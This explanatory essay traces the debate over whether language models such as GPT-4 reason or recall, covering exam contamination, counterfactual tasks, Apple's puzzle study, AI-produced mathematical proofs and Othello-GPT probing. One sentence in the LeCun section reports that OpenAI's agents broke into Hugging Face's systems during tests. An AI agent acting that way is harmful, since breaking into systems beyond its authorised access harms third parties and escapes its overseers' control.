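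In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Narayanan, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai wrote that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but "should not dominate it". They expected a person to do serious damage with AI's help long before any AI did so by itself. They also suspected that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, the harms AI was already causing should come first. Much of their case therefore depended on a guess about timing, which new models could prove wrong.

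### LeCun's optimism

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He thought language models were too limited to lead to human-level intelligence, and supported this partly with a calculation of how errors build up in long answers. Unlike the ethics camp, he worked for a large technology company and was enthusiastic about where AI was going. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI gravely threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He argued the same case alongside Melanie Mitchell at the Munk debate in Toronto later that month.

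LeCun's reasoning rested only partly on the limits of current models. He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though he expected it to take many years. He thought engineers would make them safe as they built them, and compared people who worried to someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe before anyone had invented one. If a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". He also thought it would be a mistake to keep research under lock and key. He could therefore stay optimistic even if the models improved greatly, but his optimism depended on companies noticing danger in time and being willing to stop.

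### Ability and risk, person by person

Hinton and Agüera y Arcas both credited the models with understanding, but of the two only Hinton worried most about extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Agüera y Arcas and three Montreal academics write that current models "arguably" have a form of understanding but are also easy to fool. They put surveillance, manipulation and military misuse ahead of extinction. They argue that before an AI could do without people, it would need fully automated mines, chip factories and power stations, and that people would have many chances to intervene while building them. They acknowledge the argument's weak point, which is that an AI might persuade people to do the work for it. Their answer is to teach the public to resist manipulation as they resist phishing emails, which seems inadequate against an adversary cleverer than its targets.

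Bender gave her own list of dangers that summer in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article she wrote with Alex Hanna of DAIR. The table lists her and Hinton alongside the others.

| Person | View of model ability in 2023 | Risk they put first |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Models handle form without meaning | Present harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and discrimination |
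| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Useful but oversold | Misplaced trust, exploited workers and insecure products |
| Murray Shanahan | Powerful, but simple chatbots have no beliefs in the full sense | People misjudging systems because they seem human |
| Gary Marcus | Unreliable, and not a route to AGI | Wide use of poorly controlled systems, including by criminals |
| Yann LeCun | Fluent but shallow | No extinction threat; he objected to restricting research |
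| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Some understanding, with serious gaps | Surveillance, manipulation and military misuse |
| Yoshua Bengio | Good enough to pass the Turing test | Misuse, and progress too fast for societies to adapt |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Real understanding | Losing control of machines more intelligent than people |

Several researchers in the dispute have since restated their positions with little change. Bender still wrote in 2026 that models manipulate form. Narayanan and Kapoor now call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and add that this "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

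LeCun, who has left Meta and founded a company called AMI Labs, has conceded a little about what current AI can do. In April 2026 he still said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul that October he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, 2026, in Korean). This large exception fits poorly with Mitchell and Krakauer's expectation that people would keep the advantage on roughly the kind of problem found in much of mathematics, where a few compact principles matter more than a mass of recorded facts.

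LeCun has not changed his view on risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents had done what people asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right about the cause, but he is blaming experts for doing their job badly, and in 2023 he had said that experts could be trusted to keep AI safe.

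## Did GPT-4's results show reasoning or recall?

LeCun's complaint that AI only replays what people already know was also the main objection to GPT-4's test scores in 2023. A model recalls an answer if it reproduces one from its training text, perhaps with small changes. It reasons if it works the answer out from the information in the question, by steps that would still succeed if the details were different. Both can lead to the same correct answer, so a score alone doesn't show which the model used, and most real answers involve some of each. For example, a person multiplying 27 by 6 recalls that 7 times 6 is 42 and then works out what to carry. To tell reasoning from recall, researchers had to find questions that a model could not have seen, or change familiar ones and compare the results.

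### Exam scores and the search for copied questions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores on more than thirty exams and parts of exams written for people. The best known is a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in most American states take before they can practise. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored at about the 10th. OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions and reported the share it found for each exam.

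| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Questions found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 (about 90th percentile) | 213/400 (about 10th) | 0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) | 39% |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87/150 (99th–100th) | 43/150 (31st–33rd) | 3% |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 | 3% |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | 92% |
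| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 (6th–12th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) | 4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) | 0% |

GPT-4 did better than about 99% of the students in a biology semifinal, yet it got 30 points on the AMC 10, where a blank answer sheet earns 37.5 (1.5 points for each of 25 questions). It is hard to imagine a person with both results. They fit the suspicion that GPT-4 did best where remembered facts count most, but other results fit it less well. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on the literature exam, though the web is full of essays about literature. In calculus, it got the second-highest grade, while its predecessor got the lowest.

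Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. OpenAI checked for it by removing spaces and symbols from the exams and the training text, then picking three random 50-character strings from each question. If any string appeared in the training text, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI then scored the exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 without the contaminated questions, so it probably wasn't reciting their answers. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

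The search can produce both false positives and false negatives, as OpenAI acknowledges. It flagged 92% of the literature exam, probably because the exam reprints passages from published books. False negatives matter more. If a practice question on the web has Ms Ortiz suing a florist for $60,000, and the exam has Mr Shah suing a baker for $40,000, the text may not match even though the legal problem is the same. OpenAI also disclosed that it had deliberately included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data, and it advised readers not to treat that score as a fresh test.

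### Coding problems on either side of a date

Narayanan and Kapoor had better evidence of recall. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they describe how the programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard and their age made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would be 1 in 184,756, the number of ways to choose ten problems from twenty.

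Narayanan and Kapoor then narrowed the gap between older and newer problems to about a week. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but solved none from after 12 September. Easy problems can't have become that much harder in a week. GPT-4 had no internet access, but when they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one.

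Contamination doesn't affect OpenAI's own Codeforces result, because the company used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. But anyone who had tested it on old problems would have been badly misled about how well it could program. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't compare old and new questions on the other exams because they had no clean way to sort them by date. They thought the bar exam was probably uncontaminated, since OpenAI's outside collaborators seem to have written a new one.

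They also doubted whether a new exam would be enough. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, and a model that has read thousands of them can answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. "Memorization is a spectrum", they wrote. This is a good reason not to infer from an exam result that a model could do a lawyer's job. It is less clearly a reason to doubt that the model reasons, because people who practise on old papers also need less reasoning in the exam.

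Narayanan and Kapoor wanted somebody to change the details of questions systematically. Melanie Mitchell had already got a wrong answer from ChatGPT by rewording a question from a business-school exam. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers then tried her wording on GPT-4, and it answered correctly every time.

### Whom did GPT-4 beat?

GPT-4's reported 90th percentile on the bar exam had another weakness, unrelated to memory, in the choice of comparison group. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the figure came from approximate score conversions for the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general.

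The same score was at the 69th percentile of a recent July group, according to Tech Brew (2024). Boing Boing (2024) quotes Martínez's estimates that, among first-time test takers, GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, he estimated that it was at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) adds that these researchers graded the essays without bar examiners' standard rubrics and presented only GPT-4's best performances.

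GPT-4's score was still high enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam. Martínez's recalculation corrects the comparison with people but doesn't show how GPT-4 reached its answers. The essay results give the critics some support. In the essays, candidates must apply the law at length to an unfamiliar story, and GPT-4 did worse on them, relative to people, than on the exam overall.

### The unicorn and the eggs

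The Microsoft researchers who wrote *Sparks* avoided standard tests because nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that GPT-4 had seen them, a reason Narayanan and Kapoor would have accepted. Instead, they spent several months conversing with an early, unreleased version of the model. They invented tasks that they thought nobody would have written down, and followed up on its answers.

The most famous task was to draw a unicorn. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, Bubeck had been using a chatbot powered by GPT-4 to make up unicorn bedtime stories for his daughter, and wondered what it "thought" a unicorn looked like. He asked it to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures by giving the positions of lines and shapes. The result was crude but recognisable. Bubeck thought the crudeness showed that "it didn't copy it from the Internet".

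The poor drawing is evidence against word-for-word copying, but nobody could search the training data for something similar. In a better follow-up test, the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the animal back into a unicorn, which it did. To put the horn in the right place, it had to work out from a list of positions and shapes where the head was.

In another task, they asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. According to a *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald, GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and resting the laptop on top to make a flat platform for the rest. The plan is sensible and probably had not been published before, but it is only one answer to one question. Repeating the question with one egg, on which the laptop would tip over, would have shown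 whether GPT-4 was reasoning about weight or had only learned that flat things go under other things.

The researchers also reported failures. In one, retold by the computer scientist Cal Newport, they gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 works, since 42 + 64 = 106, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. They also asked it for a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made sense. GPT-4 reversed the words, but the result was nonsense because it had not chosen a first line that would work backwards.

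The Microsoft team thought these tasks were hard for GPT-4 because they require planning, and a model that produces one token after another can't go back and change the beginning. The blog post Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a test designed around the same weakness. Its author asked for three numbers that make a prime when written side by side. GPT-4 offered 2, 3 and 7, but 237 is 3 × 79. (1, 2 and 7 would have worked.)

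*Sparks* also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the view in that blog post's title. On sums like the one above, with random single-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right 58% of the time when it answered immediately and 100% of the time when it wrote out the steps. Writing out the steps helps a system that can do each step but loses track of the whole calculation, but it wouldn't help one that could only look up complete answers.

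Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiments because they had been run on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said that the version on sale was less powerful. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-4 got 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before its training on human preferences and 74.0% afterwards. Both statements may be true, since fine-tuning could affect drawing in code without affecting exam scores, but outsiders had no way of checking. The introduction to Microsoft's paper calls its approach "subjective and informal", and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the *Times* that big companies were turning the research paper into a form of public relations. That criticism is a little harsh, since the paper has a frank chapter on the model's failures, but readers still had to place a great deal of trust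 in one company's account of its conversations with another company's secret model.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

During 2023, several groups ran the kind of experiment Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted. The experiments mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores don't describe current models.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, began with false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. Kosinski wrote new stories so that the models could not have read them. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, posted in February 2023, he reported that a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 solved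 93% of the tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A transparent bag makes the task easier for a system that tracks what Sam knows, but a system that has only learned how such stories usually end will give the usual answer despite the change, as GPT-3.5 did.

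Kosinski then made his test much stricter. Each of his 40 tasks now came in eight versions, including some in which the person's belief was true. To get credit for a task, a model had to answer all sixteen questions about these versions correctly. Random guessing would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%, so Ullman had been right about it. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, whereas a system that had only learned the usual ending would have failed nearly all of them.

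Zhaofeng Wu of MIT and his colleagues applied the idea of changing one rule to eleven different tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. Their simplest example is addition. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The sum then goes as follows:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one nine and no units. Write 0 and carry 1.
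2. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, so the answer is 100.

This can be checked in base 10, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

GPT-4 got almost all two-digit sums right in base 10 and far fewer in base 9, where the method is the same one children learn but with nine in place of ten. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and write about, than in base 9. Wu and his colleagues also asked it simpler questions about counting in the unusual base, to check that it had understood the instructions. The researchers found a similar drop in other tasks, such as judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places, or predicting the output of Python programs if lists were numbered from one.

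People would do worse in base 9 too, at least at first, so the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no general method. It did better than chance on most of the changed tasks. But a person who adds well and has time to be careful would eventually get nearly all the base-9 sums right, and GPT-4 did not, even when it could write out its working.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and his colleagues at Princeton looked for signs of the training task in GPT-4's answers. They asked it to decode messages written in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". The decoding method is the same for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Its answers tended towards text that people would be more likely to write.

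This is about as close as an experiment has come to showing a language model behaving like a stochastic parrot. But probability alone can't easily explain how GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences correctly. It couldn't have guessed them from how sentences usually go, so it must have applied the rule to the letters. GPT-4 seems to have had both a real method for decoding and a strong bias towards likely text, and the two often conflicted.

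Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues found an even steeper decline in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. An accumulation of small errors doesn't explain this drop. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit numbers, so a steady error rate per product that gave 59% on the smaller problem would give about 39% on the larger. Wrong answers often had the right first and last digits, which need only part of the calculation. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Dziri and her colleagues also trained GPT-3 on a vast number of multiplications. A pupil who had learned the method could apply it to larger numbers, but GPT-3 became nearly perfect on the sizes it had practised and failed almost completely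 on larger ones.

In a similar dispute about analogies, the follow-up had the opposite result. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* describes work by Taylor Webb and his colleagues, who found that GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some analogy tests. In one type of question, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used shuffled alphabets, people did well but the models did much worse. Webb's group replied that the models lost count of where each letter came in the new alphabet. When the group let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

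A model can therefore fail a changed task because it lacks a skill largely unrelated to the reasoning being tested, or succeed because it has practiced something similar. Still, the 2023 results together are hard to explain as either pure recall or dependable reasoning. A model that only recalled stored answers would have got almost nothing right in base 9 arithmetic or on unlikely messages, and one that reasoned dependably would have lost far less accuracy.

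### Apple's puzzles

By 2025, companies were selling "reasoning models", trained to write a long chain of working before answering. McCoy and his colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, and found it much better at their tasks than GPT-4, though it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text than when it was an unlikely one. A paper from Apple then restarted the argument.

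In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and five colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

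Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds got everything wrong. Close to that point, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. One Claude model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that its training data might have included few examples of the river puzzle. Marcus welcomed the paper, whose findings were consistent with what he had been saying about neural networks for decades.

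*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the quickest rebuttal, pointed out that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve river puzzles that have no solution. In these harder puzzles, six or more pairs of people had to cross in a boat that held three. Alex Lawsen wrote the paper with an Anthropic model, which he listed as the first author.

The rebuttal also argued that the models had run out of space to list their moves. This argument is weaker, because the models could write up to about 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten disks would need about 10,000 tokens, and the limit would matter only from about thirteen disks. The models were failing well before that point. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

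When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote one easily. This shows that they had the method in some form, but it is almost worthless as evidence against recall because the program appears in many programming textbooks. Apple's result is weak evidence against understanding, since plenty of people who understand the puzzle perfectly well would make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. Marcus replied that people build computers precisely because computers are better than people at such things. He is right, but his objection is about the models' reliability.

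That July, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and his colleagues reran the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they left out the impossible river crossings, a reasoning model solved crossings with more than a hundred pairs, but it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The rerun mostly undermined the earlier river result, which had looked like the better evidence that success depended on familiarity, but the failure on long sequences of moves remained.

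### Proofs nobody had written

All of these tests used questions with known answers, so a critic could always suspect that the model's training data included something similar. Using unsolved mathematics problems removes part of that suspicion, but people can still mistake an existing solution for a new one. The first big claim that a model had solved such problems came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to AI Chief, the model had found solutions already in the academic literature.

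Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in a top journal if people had done it alone.

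On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved, out of roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. By 10 October, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT's most expensive version.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge had proposed it in 1991. It concerns waves that come to a focus, and roughly states that very strong focusing can't last, so that at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its worst. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI Announces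 Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, a Chinese news article, reports that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had it in Lean the next day. (Lean is a programming language for proofs. A small, dependable program checks that each step follows from the ones before it.)

On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The problem is about two numbers that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers, its determinant and its permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the three-by-three grid of the numbers 1 to 9:

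- determinant: 1(45 − 48) − 2(36 − 42) + 3(32 − 35) = 0
- permanent: 1(45 + 48) + 2(36 + 42) + 3(32 + 35) = 450

The formulas for the determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but the determinant has a shortcut for large grids that keeps the number of additions and multiplications below some fixed power of n, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's gives an exponent of 5/4. A fixed power of n, say n^k, is exp(k log n). Since 4/3 and 5/4 are both more than 1, either bound eventually overtakes n^k, however large k is, which proves the conjecture.

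These results can't be recall of known answers, because the training data contained no proof to recall. The Erdős mistake of 2025 is a reason to check this carefully each time, since an obscure problem may have a published solution that everyone forgot. A forgotten proof isn't plausible for VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had been trying to prove for more than forty years. Aaronson notes that the proofs don't even use Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that Ketan Mulmuley built to attack a question these proofs also answer.

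The models did recombine old techniques, as a critic might point out. Both proofs end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and the hard part is finding a combination that works. Trying combinations at random and letting Lean reject the bad ones would not find one. If a short proof had 1,000 tokens, with ten plausible continuations at each one, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each. Something in the model must therefore direct the search towards helpful steps, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics.

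Sometimes the literature even favored the wrong answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's answer to a question from the late 1960s about how fast computers can multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. The time grows roughly as n raised to some power, and over the decades he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the power was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A program that only produced the most likely continuation of the literature would have agreed with his colleagues. OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Yang reports that hundreds of papers had assumed it was true.

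The evidence is also easier to trust than that in *Sparks*. In 2023, checking the unicorn drawing required access to a model that OpenAI had not released. Even a reader who distrusts OpenAI can use Lean to check that the company's proof is valid, however the company produced it. Outsiders know less about how much help the models had. For example, only ten of the October proofs came with OpenAI's prompts. But the use of AI in research is no longer limited to the companies' own experiments. Aaronson quotes three computer scientists who had just solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" their main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

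### What a proof leaves open

The models of 2026 could reason well even if GPT-4 mostly recited, because they are larger and companies have trained them at length on problems with checkable answers. Their performance therefore doesn't show that Hinton was right about GPT-4 in 2023. The best evidence about GPT-4 still comes from tests of the time that altered familiar tasks. On those, it seems to have reasoned inconsistently and relied heavily on familiarity.

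The proofs refute the "stochastic parrot" claim only in its looser sense, that the system just repeats its training data, because such a system could not have proved VP ≠ VNP. A parrot in Bender's sense can produce something new without understanding it.

Her version is hard to test with mathematics. A proof in Lean consists of symbols, and the checker accepts or rejects it without connecting those symbols to anything. An octopus that had overheard enough mathematics might prove a theorem and still be unable to pick out a coconut. But nobody can point to a permanent. If a person understands permanents by knowing how to calculate them and what follows from facts about them, then a model that can prove a new theorem about them has a good deal of that understanding. Piantadosi and Hill's theory that concepts get their meaning from their roles directly implies this. Anyone who thinks meaning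 needs a link to the world has to explain what that link is for a mathematician and why a model lacks it.

Intent is harder to settle. In 2023 James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told Communications of the ACM that language models have "no intentionality and no objectives". A long proof makes it difficult to maintain that they have no objectives in the ordinary sense of the word, because many of its intermediate results are included only because later steps depend on them. That looks like a plan, and whether the network represents one is a question for research on its internal activity. But communicative intent, in Bender and Koller's sense, means having something to convey to someone. People chose the problems and published the answers, and nothing in the proofs suggests that the model wanted mathematicians to know them.

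OpenAI called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This sounds like Bender's view that readers supply the meaning of a machine's text. But the proof of local smoothing was already correct before those experts began to read it, whereas the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", was worth something only because A read it and was pleased.

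## Do the models build an internal picture of the world?

A proof is valid whatever produced it, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't show what happens inside a model. Bender and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, while Sutskever and Hinton thought that accurate prediction would lead a network to build one. Since 2022, researchers have been testing both claims by examining the insides of networks.

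In research on systems that learn by trial and error, "world model" usually means a component that predicts the results of an action. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers who study the insides of language models have converged on a weaker meaning, an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. If the data are records of chess games, the hidden state is the position on the board. The 2021 passage denied that there was "any" model of the world, so its denial covers this weaker meaning too.

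### Probes and interventions

At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer transforms. These numbers have no labels, so to find out whether they contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier. They run the model on many texts for which they know the right answer, record the activations, and train the probe to give the answer from the activations alone. Then they test the probe on new texts.

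The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights for "this review is favourable" were 1, 0 and 4. The score would be 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and a high score means the probe classifies the review as favourable.

A successful probe can still mislead. It may have computed the answer itself from information that any network would pass along, which is a greater risk with complicated probes. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network whose parameters are still random. The model may also contain the information but never use it. To rule that out, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, run the rest of the model, and see whether its output changes as it should.

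### A network that never saw the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter discs placed much earlier.

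Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the GPT type, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move. Each token named the square of one move, such as E3. The researchers gave the network no rules, no picture of the board, and no indication that E3 is next to E4.

On new games of Othello, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was only 0.02% when they tested it on games it could not have seen.

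They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong, or about one per board. The same kind of probe on an untrained network got 26.2% wrong, or about seventeen per board. Training had therefore led the network to encode something very like the board in its activations.

The intervention tested whether the network used its internal picture of the board. If a row has a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped something in another direction. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network by adjusting its activations until the probe showed one disc in the other colour, while leaving the list of moves unchanged.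 Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 mistakes on average, counting both missed moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference.

In another thousand cases, they edited the internal board into positions that no legal game can reach, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game record could have contained the right answer for such a position, so the network must have been working out its moves from the internal board.

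Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, so sceptics could still argue that the more complicated probe may have been partly working out the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to how the linear probes were trained. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to read black and white, but the network represents which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Turning "mine" into "black" means reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also flip a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and this worked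 as well as the original, more elaborate edit.

They also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so there may be a way to find them with less computation. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves at that stage, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

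Othello is an unusually easy case because a list of moves fixes the position exactly, whereas people who write ordinary text may joke, lie or leave out what everyone knows. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But they had trained the models on Othello moves for the purpose. The result extends beyond one small network, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary writing builds anything similar.

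### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. On names the probe had not seen, its predictions for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the real coordinates. The figure was 86% for places within the United States and 36% for places within New York City, many of them obscure. Probes could also read dates, including the years when historical figures died (84%) and newspaper headlines appeared (75%).

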